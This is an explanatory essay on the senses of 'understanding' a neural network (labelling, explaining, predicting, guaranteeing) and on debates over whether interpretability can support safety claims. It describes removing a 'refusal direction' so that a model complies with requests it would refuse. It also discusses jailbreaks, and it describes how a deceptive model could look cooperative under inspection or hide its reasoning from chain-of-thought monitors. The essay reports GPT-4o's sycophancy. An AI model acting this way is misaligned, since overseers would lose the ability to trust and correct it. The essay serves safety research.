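# What "Understanding" a Neural Network Means in AI Safety Claims

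## Four meanings of "understanding" a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The numbers that determine those calculations are called weights. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights over a very large set of examples until the outputs are good, rather than setting them by hand. The people who trained a network can therefore list every number in it and still be unable to explain how it arrives at a particular answer.

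In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to read this code in an ordinary course. After training, millions of weights hold whatever the network has learned about cats, dogs and balloons. Researchers can inspect every weight, so in one sense they have a complete description. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the processing worked.

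Interpretability research tries to close this gap. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Much of the work is motivated by safety, because an overseer who could see how a system reaches its decisions might catch a plan to deceive before the system acted on it. Claims to understand a model therefore appear in arguments that it is safe, and they are often vague. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher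 should have known the statement was false.

That claim was wrong on any reading. Claims are harder to judge when researchers have achieved something but people disagree about what it amounts to. The researchers may have named some of a network's internal parts, or worked out how it produces one behaviour. They may be able to forecast what it will do next, or show that some harmful output cannot occur. People call all of these "understanding", but they support very different conclusions.

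### What researchers look at inside a network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next.

A single neuron, meaning one position in such a list, often responds to several unrelated subjects, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that they take to represent something. For example, it might be a particular mixture of those several thousand numbers that is strong whenever the text concerns Texas. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires a feature to be causally relevant, so that turning it up or down changes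 how the model behaves with respect to the concept.

The main tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If *h* is a list of activations, *z* records how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and *D(z)* is the reconstruction, then training in the standard version minimises, on average,

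‖*h* − *D(z)*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second grows with the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions instead fix how many entries may be active, commonly between 32 and 150. The result is a list of active entries and their strengths, such as a lot of "Texas", some "capital city", and a little of an entry nobody has identified. The dictionary entries come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which an entry is most active and chooses a name that fits.

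To build a probe, a researcher picks a piece of information in advance, such as whether a sentence is in French, collects activations from French and non-French text, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the probe alone cannot show whether the network uses it.

To find out what a component does, researchers intervene on the network by removing, swapping or adding something in its activations, then see how the output changes. Interventions are also the usual test of a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin.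 It might have memorised the pairing of Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas. The researchers traced a chain of features from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" together with "capital" to "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

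Lindsey and colleagues traced the chain in a more readable replacement network, built from 30 million features, that only approximates Claude. They consider a traced circuit a hypothesis, so the swap matters because it supports that hypothesis with evidence from Claude itself. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route, so the chain is a real part of the mechanism but not all of it.

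A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and the inputs it receives later. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes an example from Caruana and colleagues, whose model estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. This pattern held in past records, but if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it might treat asthmatics less aggressively, and the pattern would no longer hold.

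### The scope of each claim

With these terms in hand, the four senses can have exact definitions.

| Sense | What the person can do | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Give an internal component a name that fits the inputs on which it activates | A component, on the inputs someone observed |
| Explaining | Describe, and test by intervention, the internal steps that produce one behaviour on a stated set of inputs | A behaviour, on the prompts someone tested |
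| Predicting | Say correctly in advance what the network will do on inputs that were not used to build the explanation | Unseen inputs, usually with some rate of error |
| Guaranteeing | Show that something never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability, over a whole stated domain of inputs | Every input in the domain |

Suppose a researcher runs an SAE on a chat model that refuses harmful requests, and finds a feature that is active when users ask how to make weapons or poisons, and rarely otherwise. Naming this feature "harmful request" is labelling. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) selected features like this systematically in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. For each feature, they took the share of correctly refused prompts on which it was active, subtracted the share for harmless prompts that the model had answered, and kept the features with the largest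 differences. A large difference shows that the feature and the refusals occur together on those prompts, but not whether the feature contributes to the refusal or merely accompanies it.

To explain the refusals, the researcher has to describe what happens inside the model between the request and the reply, and then test that description by intervening. A common approach is to subtract the average activations over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones, and scale the result to length one to get a "refusal direction" *r*. Removing this direction from the activations *x*, by replacing *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*, makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Adding enough of it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The researcher can then claim that this direction has a causal role in refusal on the prompts she tested. This is only part of an explanation,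 because it leaves out how the model gets from the words of the request to the direction. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that can steer refusal need not be the model's only or complete representation of it.

Understanding as prediction means that a researcher can say how a model will behave on prompts she hasn't tested, such as whether it will refuse the same request in Welsh or when the user spreads it over five messages. She commits to an answer, runs the model, and counts how often she was right. Research on refusal shows why testing new prompts is necessary. A direction found on safety prompts accounts for much of the refusal on those prompts, but it is an incomplete account of refusal in general. Joad and colleagues looked at eleven sets of prompts, which included questions too incomplete to answer and requests for things the model cannot do. Removing the safety direction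 largely suppressed the safety refusals but left many of the others in place.

An example of a guarantee is that no request of up to a thousand words, in any language or phrasing, ever gets the model to give working instructions for a weapon. Formally, for every input *x* in the domain *X*, the output *f(x)* is not harmful. A probabilistic guarantee is that if requests come from a distribution *P*, the chance of a harmful output is at most ε. A good record on tested prompts falls far short of either guarantee. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so nobody can check them one by one, and a single harmful output would disprove the first guarantee.

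A guarantee also needs an exact statement of what it rules out. "Working instructions for a weapon" is hard to define exactly. Safety arguments often concern dangerous cognition, which is even harder to define. The term means internal processing that would lead to serious harm, such as planning to deceive overseers, and it has no agreed formal definition. A researcher who wants to guarantee that a network has none must first choose a definition, and readers may reasonably dispute that choice.

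### Why the four are not steps on a ladder

The claims in the table get broader from top to bottom, but the four senses are only loosely successive stages, because a person can have one kind of understanding without the ones above it.

Prediction is the simplest case. Someone who has read ten thousand of a model's conversations may predict its next refusal quite well without knowing anything about its activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare predictions made without an account of the reasons to an oracle's prophecies, which a listener can reasonably believe only on outside grounds, such as the oracle's past record. Predictions based on a network's past behaviour have the same kind of support, which distribution shift undermines. Even so, past behaviour can be as useful for prediction as access to a model's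 internals. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave under changed circumstances. The agents did no better with tools that read the model's activations than with transcripts alone.

A wrong account of the mechanism can also predict the right answers. Suppose two programs sort a list of names. One repeatedly picks out the earliest name that remains, and the other splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both produce the same output for every list, so someone who mistook one for the other would still predict the output correctly while misdescribing how the program produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful when it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that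 the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the model's own over some distribution of data. A safety argument about hidden reasoning needs explanatory faithfulness, because a deceptive model and an honest one might give identical answers throughout a test.

Conversely, a mechanism can be known on a narrow set of prompts while the rest of the behaviour stays uncertain. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found that features for the coming rhyme word were often active before the model began the second line. Intervening on those features changed how the line ended, which is good evidence of planning in the poems where they appear. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated, and could not tell whether their tools had missed them in the others or whether the model sometimes does not plan. A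 reader therefore cannot know in advance whether a new poem would show these features. More broadly, their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the results as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but do not guarantee that it operates in others.

An engineer can guarantee something about a network's behavior without being able to explain it. If the network accepts only a thousand possible inputs, she can run all of them and establish that a certain output never occurs, without looking at any activations. For larger domains, a formal proof may establish the same thing. But even when she knows that one output is ruled out, she may have no idea which of the permitted outputs will appear.

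### Definitions in use

Researchers' own definitions of understanding differ. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from many of the field's research groups, defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one.

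The first option is very demanding. Predicting a network's behavior on arbitrary inputs would come close to a guarantee about that behavior, and the predictions must come from knowledge of mechanisms, so someone who predicts well only from reading many transcripts does not qualify. The option after the "or" is much easier to meet. A researcher who can switch refusal off with the direction *r* has used knowledge of internals to reach a practical goal, so by this definition she has some understanding of the network even if she cannot predict which new prompts it will refuse. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it can mislead readers who hear that a team "understands" refusal and assume the demanding version.

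Sharkey and colleagues also divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. A project that stops after describing the parts has produced labels or untested hypotheses, which become explanations when they are validated by intervention.

Lipton addressed the problem earlier, in ordinary machine learning rather than AI safety. He found that authors often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covered "several distinct ideas". One is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as a proof that training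 a linear model will converge to a unique solution. Post hoc explanations are a separate category that includes verbal justifications and maps of the image regions that mattered. They can be useful without showing how the model works, but they can also be plausible and wrong.

These ideas only partly match the four senses. Decomposability resembles labelling, but it requires every part to be meaningful, not just a selection. A person can work out a simulatable model's output by hand for any input, which would give full prediction, but no large language model is close to simulatable. The proof about training is a kind of guarantee, but it covers where the training procedure ends up, not what the finished model will do. Lipton advised that any claim of interpretability should fix a specific definition. He found that the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks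 are not is true under some definitions but not others. For example, a linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs is neither easy to simulate nor easy to break into meaningful parts.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a meaningful understanding of a network requires an account short enough to communicate. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play, and a person who knows them understands how to play. Go has no known description of that sort. In their view, the code and training recipe for a neural network can be described briefly enough, but so far the trained network cannot. By this measure, a catalogue of 30 million accurately labelled features would not be understanding unless someone could also explain briefly how the features work together. Brevity alone is not enough, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also tie understanding to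 compression, point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document but does not obviously help anyone understand it better.

### Deep Blue, a system whose builders knew every part

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. They claim that its engineers could have said exactly which one thing each number in the program stood for, including the many numbers it generated as it ran. The engineers could also have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's play. Yudkowsky and Soares quote no engineer on this. They argue from how such programs are built, since people do not put a part into a machine without knowing what it is for.

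Most labels for a neural network's features only link the feature to something, as a biochemist does on finding that a protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease. Deep Blue's engineers knew the complete meaning of each part of their program, including that it had no other role, and they knew how the parts fitted together because they had designed them to. They could therefore explain the program's behavior and predict a good deal of it. They still could not guarantee its results, since knowing what every number means does not show that the program will never lose a game.

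The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks, help show where the difference lies. Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. Researchers know essentially everything about a trained network's implementation, which is matrix multiplication on computer chips, but they don't know its algorithm. Deep Blue's builders started from the algorithm and wrote the implementation to match.

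A demonstration from late 2024 shows the progress and limits of work on understanding language models at the time. Many chat models then gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position inside the model Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked Llama the question, some of the strongest activations were at positions whose summaries mentioned the September 11 attacks, calendar dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

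Here the explanation came from labels, and an intervention supported it. Yudkowsky, who was watching, applauded because he had never seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. He also noted that knowing something related to the meaning of millions of positions is different from knowing everything about the meaning of one, and that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

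## The view that partial understanding can grow into assurance

The Llama repair corrected one mistake on one question. Some researchers believe that results like it can accumulate until they support much broader claims, including that a model will not deceive its overseers. They disagree about how broad the final claim could be, with some hoping for a good diagnostic test and others for a statement about everything a model could ever do.

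### Opacity and the case for a brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody can see how models work. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are grown more than they are built. Developers did not design a model's mechanisms and cannot see them, so they cannot meaningfully predict whether it will take harmful actions they never intended, which makes such actions hard to rule out.

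Testing a model from the outside is less useful for detecting deceit. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may yield some information but is unreliable. Outside testing is also limited against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. A huge number of jailbreaks are possible, and developers find them only by chance or by searching for them. Someone who could look inside the model might be able to block all of them systematically. Not being able to look inside also makes it hard to prove that models pose risks such as deception and power-seeking. In April 2025 Amodei had seen no solid evidence of either in truly real-world conditions, and he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments for these risks compelling and with people who found them laughable.

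He hopes that interpretability will eventually provide something like a brain scan for models, with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, such as tendencies to lie, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would diagnose a problem, treat it and then scan again, as doctors do with an MRI. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

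These are hopes about sensitivity, the probability that a search finds a problem when one exists. A scan that detects most problems will miss some, so even complete success would not guarantee that a model has no problems. But Amodei says that the race between interpretability and AI capabilities is not all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability makes it easier to diagnose what is wrong with a model.

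He gives better support for the need than for the remedy. Even if opacity prevents prediction, inspection wouldn't necessarily make prediction possible. He acknowledges that even researchers who knew every concept and circuit in a model would have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk. As evidence that they can, he cites an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But unlike a developer checking a new model, those teams knew there was something to find.

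### Circuits that are necessary and sufficient

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the more demanding aim of fully understanding how networks work. His essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives his personal opinion. He compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can make the program print a few values as it runs and guess from those, but she learns little from each run and may be misled. With a debugger she can inspect the program's internal state directly, and she often discovers wrong assumptions she didn't know she was making. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when researchers cannot use outward behaviour to distinguish two hypotheses, for example when a model may be scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate).

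He considers a behaviour explained when researchers find a circuit that is both necessary and sufficient for it. Suppose a researcher proposes that ten components produce a behaviour. To test whether they are sufficient, she replaces the activations of everything outside the ten with uninformative values, such as averages, and checks whether the model still performs as well. To test whether they are necessary, she disables the ten and checks whether performance collapses. In a stricter test, causal scrubbing, she swaps in activations from other inputs wherever her explanation implies the swap should make no difference. If performance drops, her explanation has left something out.

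Gao wants a similar test for features. A researcher would write down when a feature is active, use only that description to simulate its activations, put the simulated values into the model, and see whether the model gets worse.

Gao acknowledges that the field is far from passing. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so they measure progress with weaker ones, on which they have advanced. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between tokens, to explain a simple behaviour. OpenAI's circuits in specially trained sparse models explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. Gao points out that AI capabilities improved very fast although nobody could define general intelligence precisely, and he sees no reason why interpretability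 should need an exact definition of full understanding. The comparison with capabilities supports continuing the research, but a safety argument needs more, because someone has to decide at a particular moment whether the explanation is complete enough to rely on.

Gao thinks current models are worth studying even though they will soon be obsolete. He expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from them, but he thinks knowledge of *why* a safety technique works will carry over. He compares a technique that works for unknown reasons to broken software that someone fixes by switching settings until it runs, and which may fail again at any time. Developers who understand the technique have a better idea of which changes would break it. He also expects to find recurring patterns, so that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, would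 teach researchers a good deal about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) calls this last hope universality, meaning that the same features and circuits arise in different networks. The evidence is best for vision models, where detectors for simple patterns recur. Each shared feature would give researchers a starting point for understanding models that don't yet exist. Olah expects universality to hold "to at least some extent", but he allows that researchers may have to learn some lessons afresh for each model. That would matter for safety because a dangerous mechanism might be unique to one model, even if that model shares many features with others.

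Readers of Gao's essay argued about whether the aim makes sense. One supporter wrote that more pragmatic methods, which use whatever internal signal helps with the task, give models an incentive to obscure that signal. Understanding what causes a problem might let developers correct the cause itself. A sceptic replied that even a narrow question about a model can require knowledge of the whole, since a perfect answer must include an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere makes it wrong. A researcher can make that argument only if she has some way to establish that she has looked everywhere.

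### Safety by enumeration

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed a way for partial understanding to grow into assurance, and Olah (2023) explained it most plainly in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He said that people most want safety research to let them say that a model will never deliberately do some particular thing in any situation it could be in. This is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training, whereas machine learning usually makes claims about averages over a distribution of inputs. There are far too many prompts to check, but if everything the model computes is a combination of features from a finite list, a researcher could check the features instead.

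Let *F* be the set of features the model has and *L* the list that researchers have compiled. They check every entry in *L*, find nothing dangerous, and conclude that the model cannot behave dangerously on any input. For the simplest version of this argument to work, four premises have to be true:

1. Features are the right units, so that everything relevant in the model's processing consists of them.
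2. The list is complete, so that every member of *F* is in *L*.
3. The labels are right, on unusual inputs as well as familiar ones.
4. Danger shows in single features, and never only in combinations of features that look harmless one by one.

The conclusion is appealing because it would cover prompts nobody has tried, but one missing or mislabelled feature could make it false.

Olah told his audience that he had no compelling definition of a feature. He did not want to define it as a property that humans understand, because models may have concepts that people lack. He said he believes in his heart that a feature is something like a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but he did not know how to define that properly. He defended working without a proper definition by pointing out that mathematicians have often started with confused definitions and improved them. That is reasonable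 for research, but it causes trouble in a safety argument, because no one can show that a list of features is complete without knowing what counts as a feature.

Most of this work also assumes that networks represent features as directions. They could in principle do otherwise. Two quantities *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, can share a single number

*t* = (⌊*Zx*⌋ + *y*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is a whole number and ⌊*Zx*⌋ is *Zx* rounded down. The coarse steps of *t* record *x* approximately, and the position within a step records *y*. Anthropic's researchers discuss this scheme in an appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition*. They suspect that models do not use such codes widely, because training would have difficulty finding them and the network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them. They offer this as a judgement and not as a result.

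The completeness of the list worries Olah most. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. In one toy network, five features fitted into two dimensions. This works when features are seldom active, because they then seldom interfere with each other. From the mathematics of compressed sensing, which concerns the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, the 2022 paper derives a limit for its toy setting. If each feature is active with probability *p*, then *m* dimensions can hold at most on the order of

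*m* / (*p* log(1/*p*))

features. When *p* falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the limit rises 500-fold. Language models have plenty of use for rare features. Olah guessed that his own name might come up once in a hundred million tokens, and models know who he is. He fears that some direction is almost never active but makes the model behave quite differently when it is. Unless researchers can untangle superposition, he said in the talk, there will always be the potential for unknown behaviours to appear suddenly.

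Existing lists of features are far from complete. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei reports a belief that even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would put coverage at about 3 per cent. Researchers who decompose a finished model also have no easy way to know how many features to look for. It is also unclear whether longer lists simply add to shorter ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-relevant features from a dictionary of about a million entries and looked for related ones in a dictionary of 34 million for the same model. By the critic's count, only 7 recurred. This is one reader's count from a small sample, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that both dictionaries were drawn from one fixed set of features.

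Olah calls the images he uses to represent a vision model's neurons "variable names", which suggest what a neuron does but don't prove it. To be sure about the neurons that detect curves, he and his colleagues wrote two papers on them and rebuilt the circuit from scratch using only their understanding of it. Nobody can do that by hand for millions of features, so Anthropic has an AI system label them. Olah acknowledges that relying on AI to audit AI raises the question of whether to trust the auditor. Labels can also be too narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's history of the field, describes a feature that people took to mean "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Someone searching a list of features for dangerous ones could miss a feature whose label is too narrow.

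In a footnote to *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's researchers themselves reject the simple form of the premise that danger shows in single features. They do not quite want to establish that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, because any model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. A model that can summarise *Othello*, for instance, needs some representation of Iago's lies. They suggest the subtler claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. The feature might help the model summarise the play but have no influence on the model's reports to a user about its own work.

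With this repair, researchers must label every feature, explain the circuits, and identify the circuits that matter. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. The explanations would have to hold over the full range of inputs and beyond it, not just for a narrow set of prompts. The subtler claim still assumes that deception has features of its own. If a model could mislead people by combining a feature for what the user believes with one for what the user wants to hear, the claim could be true of a deceptive model.

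Olah presents this as a "north star" for research and says it has a significant chance of failing. In *Interpretability Dreams* he calls the idea of enumerating features vague and highly speculative, and thinks it might become possible only if researchers solve two problems, superposition and the size of modern models. He is more hopeful about the second. For small enough circuits, claims about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning, and with enough effort researchers might break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits. Features also seem to come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, and a large database can be understandable if its entries are well organised.

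If he is right, understanding can grow piece by piece, but assurance would not grow at the same rate. A list that covers half of a model's features will help a developer find more problems than one that covers 3 per cent. With either list, though, she can rule out dangerous features only if she has grounds for thinking that the missing features resemble the ones she has seen.

### How Anthropic used features in 2026

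Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in June 2026, describe a more modest use of features. The team typically starts with a transcript in which a model does something concerning, then looks for important features that were active in it. These may indicate more general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated. The researchers can then use the features as probes to monitor other transcripts, or trace how those features contributed to the behaviour. Even this takes a lot of sifting, because an SAE works on one token at a time and a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations.

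Der and colleagues describe a working practice and announce no change in the long-term aim. But unlike enumeration, their approach starts with a problem that someone has already noticed. The team uses the dictionary to investigate that problem, so the dictionary can be useful without being complete. Monitoring with those features can catch further cases of the same problem. It helps much less with the "unknown unknowns" that Anthropic's researchers hoped in 2022 to reach, because the team has no starting point for investigating a tendency that has never shown up in a transcript. Barez and colleagues, who list the ambitious programme as one of six orientations in current research, likewise consider it unclear whether today's mechanistic methods are sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

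## The views that full understanding is out of reach

Olah and Gao both hope to explain everything that matters in a model. Many researchers doubt that anyone can do this for a system the size of a modern language model, at least in time for it to be useful. Some conclude that the field should fund and rely on other approaches to safety. Others still use interpretability tools and object only to treating a partial result as an assurance of safety.

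### Short explanations and rare cases

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make the sceptical case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is roughly a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, a far simpler model might have done the same job. They quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

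An explanation of a model can still be short if it leaves things out, but it will tend to leave out the cases that no general rule covers. Much of the model's complexity handles those cases, and risks often arise in them. Someone might say that a chat model refuses a request when its refusal direction is strongly active. That is mostly right, but it doesn't explain what happens when the model handles an oddly formatted request by some other route, which is the kind of case where an overseer would most need an explanation.

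Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models the way scientists study other complex systems. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that organisation matters more than individual parts, citing as evidence that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

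But their remedy is open to their own objection. A direction for honesty is also a drastic summary of a very large model, and it too can miss exceptions, as the refusal direction did in Joad and colleagues' tests. The argument from edge cases is a reason not to treat any short account as an assurance, whether researchers built it from the bottom up or from the top down, but it doesn't show that one kind of summary is more useful than the other.

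An explanation can also be much longer than a paragraph. A reader of Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), another sceptical essay, suggested that a successful explanation might be only a thousand times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Nobody would read it all, but people could consult it to answer particular questions.

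The same reader thought the field was very far from this. His standard was that a model rebuilt from the explanation should perform as well as the original would have with 90 per cent of its training. The well-known work on curve detectors in vision models accounted for about half of the loss, the error score that training reduces. He guessed that this was equivalent to well under 10 per cent of the training, because the last improvements in loss take far more training than the first. By this measure, an explanation can recover much of a model's performance and still miss most of what the model learned.

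Christopher Potts of Stanford University is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems" that people designed and built. He argues that they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. He has a point about access, since a researcher can record every activation in a network, run the same input again and change a single number, which nobody can do with a brain.

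But access doesn't guarantee a short explanation. A weather simulation is also closed and deterministic, yet running it may be the quickest way to learn its forecast. A single pass through a network is also more closed than an agent that searches the web and acts on what it finds. Segerie gives the example of a system that looks up a recipe and follows it. Someone who inspected only the network would not find the recipe.

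### Whether other methods do the job better

Segerie's main complaint is that people turn to interpretability for jobs that something else would do better. He goes through Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce risk and disagrees with most of them. One was that it would help researchers predict what future systems can do. The usual example is the discovery that language models quite suddenly learn to continue repeated sequences during training. Segerie points out that behavioural measurements were enough to reveal the jump. Researchers then used interpretability to connect it with induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. He also cites grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Researchers observed that effect before they explained it, too.

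He borrows an argument about deception from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. A deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. It might do as its overseers wish whenever they are clearly in charge, because that is a good way to gain influence. Its activations during a test could then look the same as those of an honestly cooperative model.

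This is a more serious problem for Amodei's brain scan than an incomplete list of features is, since even perfect readings of a model's activations in one situation might not show what it would do in another. It is less of a problem for Gao's programme, at least in principle, because a full account of the model's algorithm would cover what determines its behaviour when no overseer is present, even if that situation had never arisen.

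Segerie would rather prevent deception than detect it. He doubts that the first dangerous systems will be able to plan a takeover within a single pass through the network. He thinks they will probably need to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which overseers can read. He therefore wants developers to keep models reasoning in plain English and to train them to spell out each step. He also considers governance very important, because even complete understanding wouldn't remove every danger. He gives the example of atomic bombs, which are still dangerous even though people know how they work.

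One of the researchers he had quoted on the difficulty of detecting deception replied that the other methods are even harder. A model need not write down its deceptive reasoning legibly. If it does, training it to stop may only teach it to hide the reasoning better. Another reader objected that developers can't make a system safe by design unless they understand how it works inside. That requirement may be too strict, since engineers have often improved materials and machines before anyone had a good theory of them. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because chain-of-thought monitoring works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

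The record up to mid-2025 mostly supported Segerie's view, as Potts acknowledges. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or used a mechanistic analysis to find the remedy. Potts says he still has no success story for interpretability in safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the uses of AI become more consequential and adversarial.

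Potts does credit interpretability with improving models in other ways. For example, he says that work on induction heads led to better network designs. Segerie cites the same result as a harm. He thinks such insights speed up AI development more easily than they improve oversight, partly because developers have clear measures of capability but not of safety. He also worries that people who have worked out one mechanism will feel they understand the model, which would give them a false sense of control.

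### Nanda's portfolio of imperfect defences

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one. Like Amodei, he thought that outside testing was a poor way to catch a deceptive AI, and that such an AI would find it much harder to fake its internal processing than its answers. In May 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he explained why he had changed his mind about interpretability.

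Nanda now calls this reasoning an isolated demand for rigour. People who use it reject behavioural tests because a model can fool them, but they don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools make errors and miss features, and researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing to check an explanation against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Nanda doubts that either approach will make safeguards for superintelligence highly reliable, by which he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, barring breakthroughs he can't foresee, including any that very large numbers of AI researchers might produce.

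Nanda directed this complaint at interpretability enthusiasts, but it applies to sceptics too. Behavioural tests also miss edge cases, and none of the methods that Hendrycks, Hiscott or Segerie prefer comes with a guarantee. A fairer question is how much each method adds to the others.

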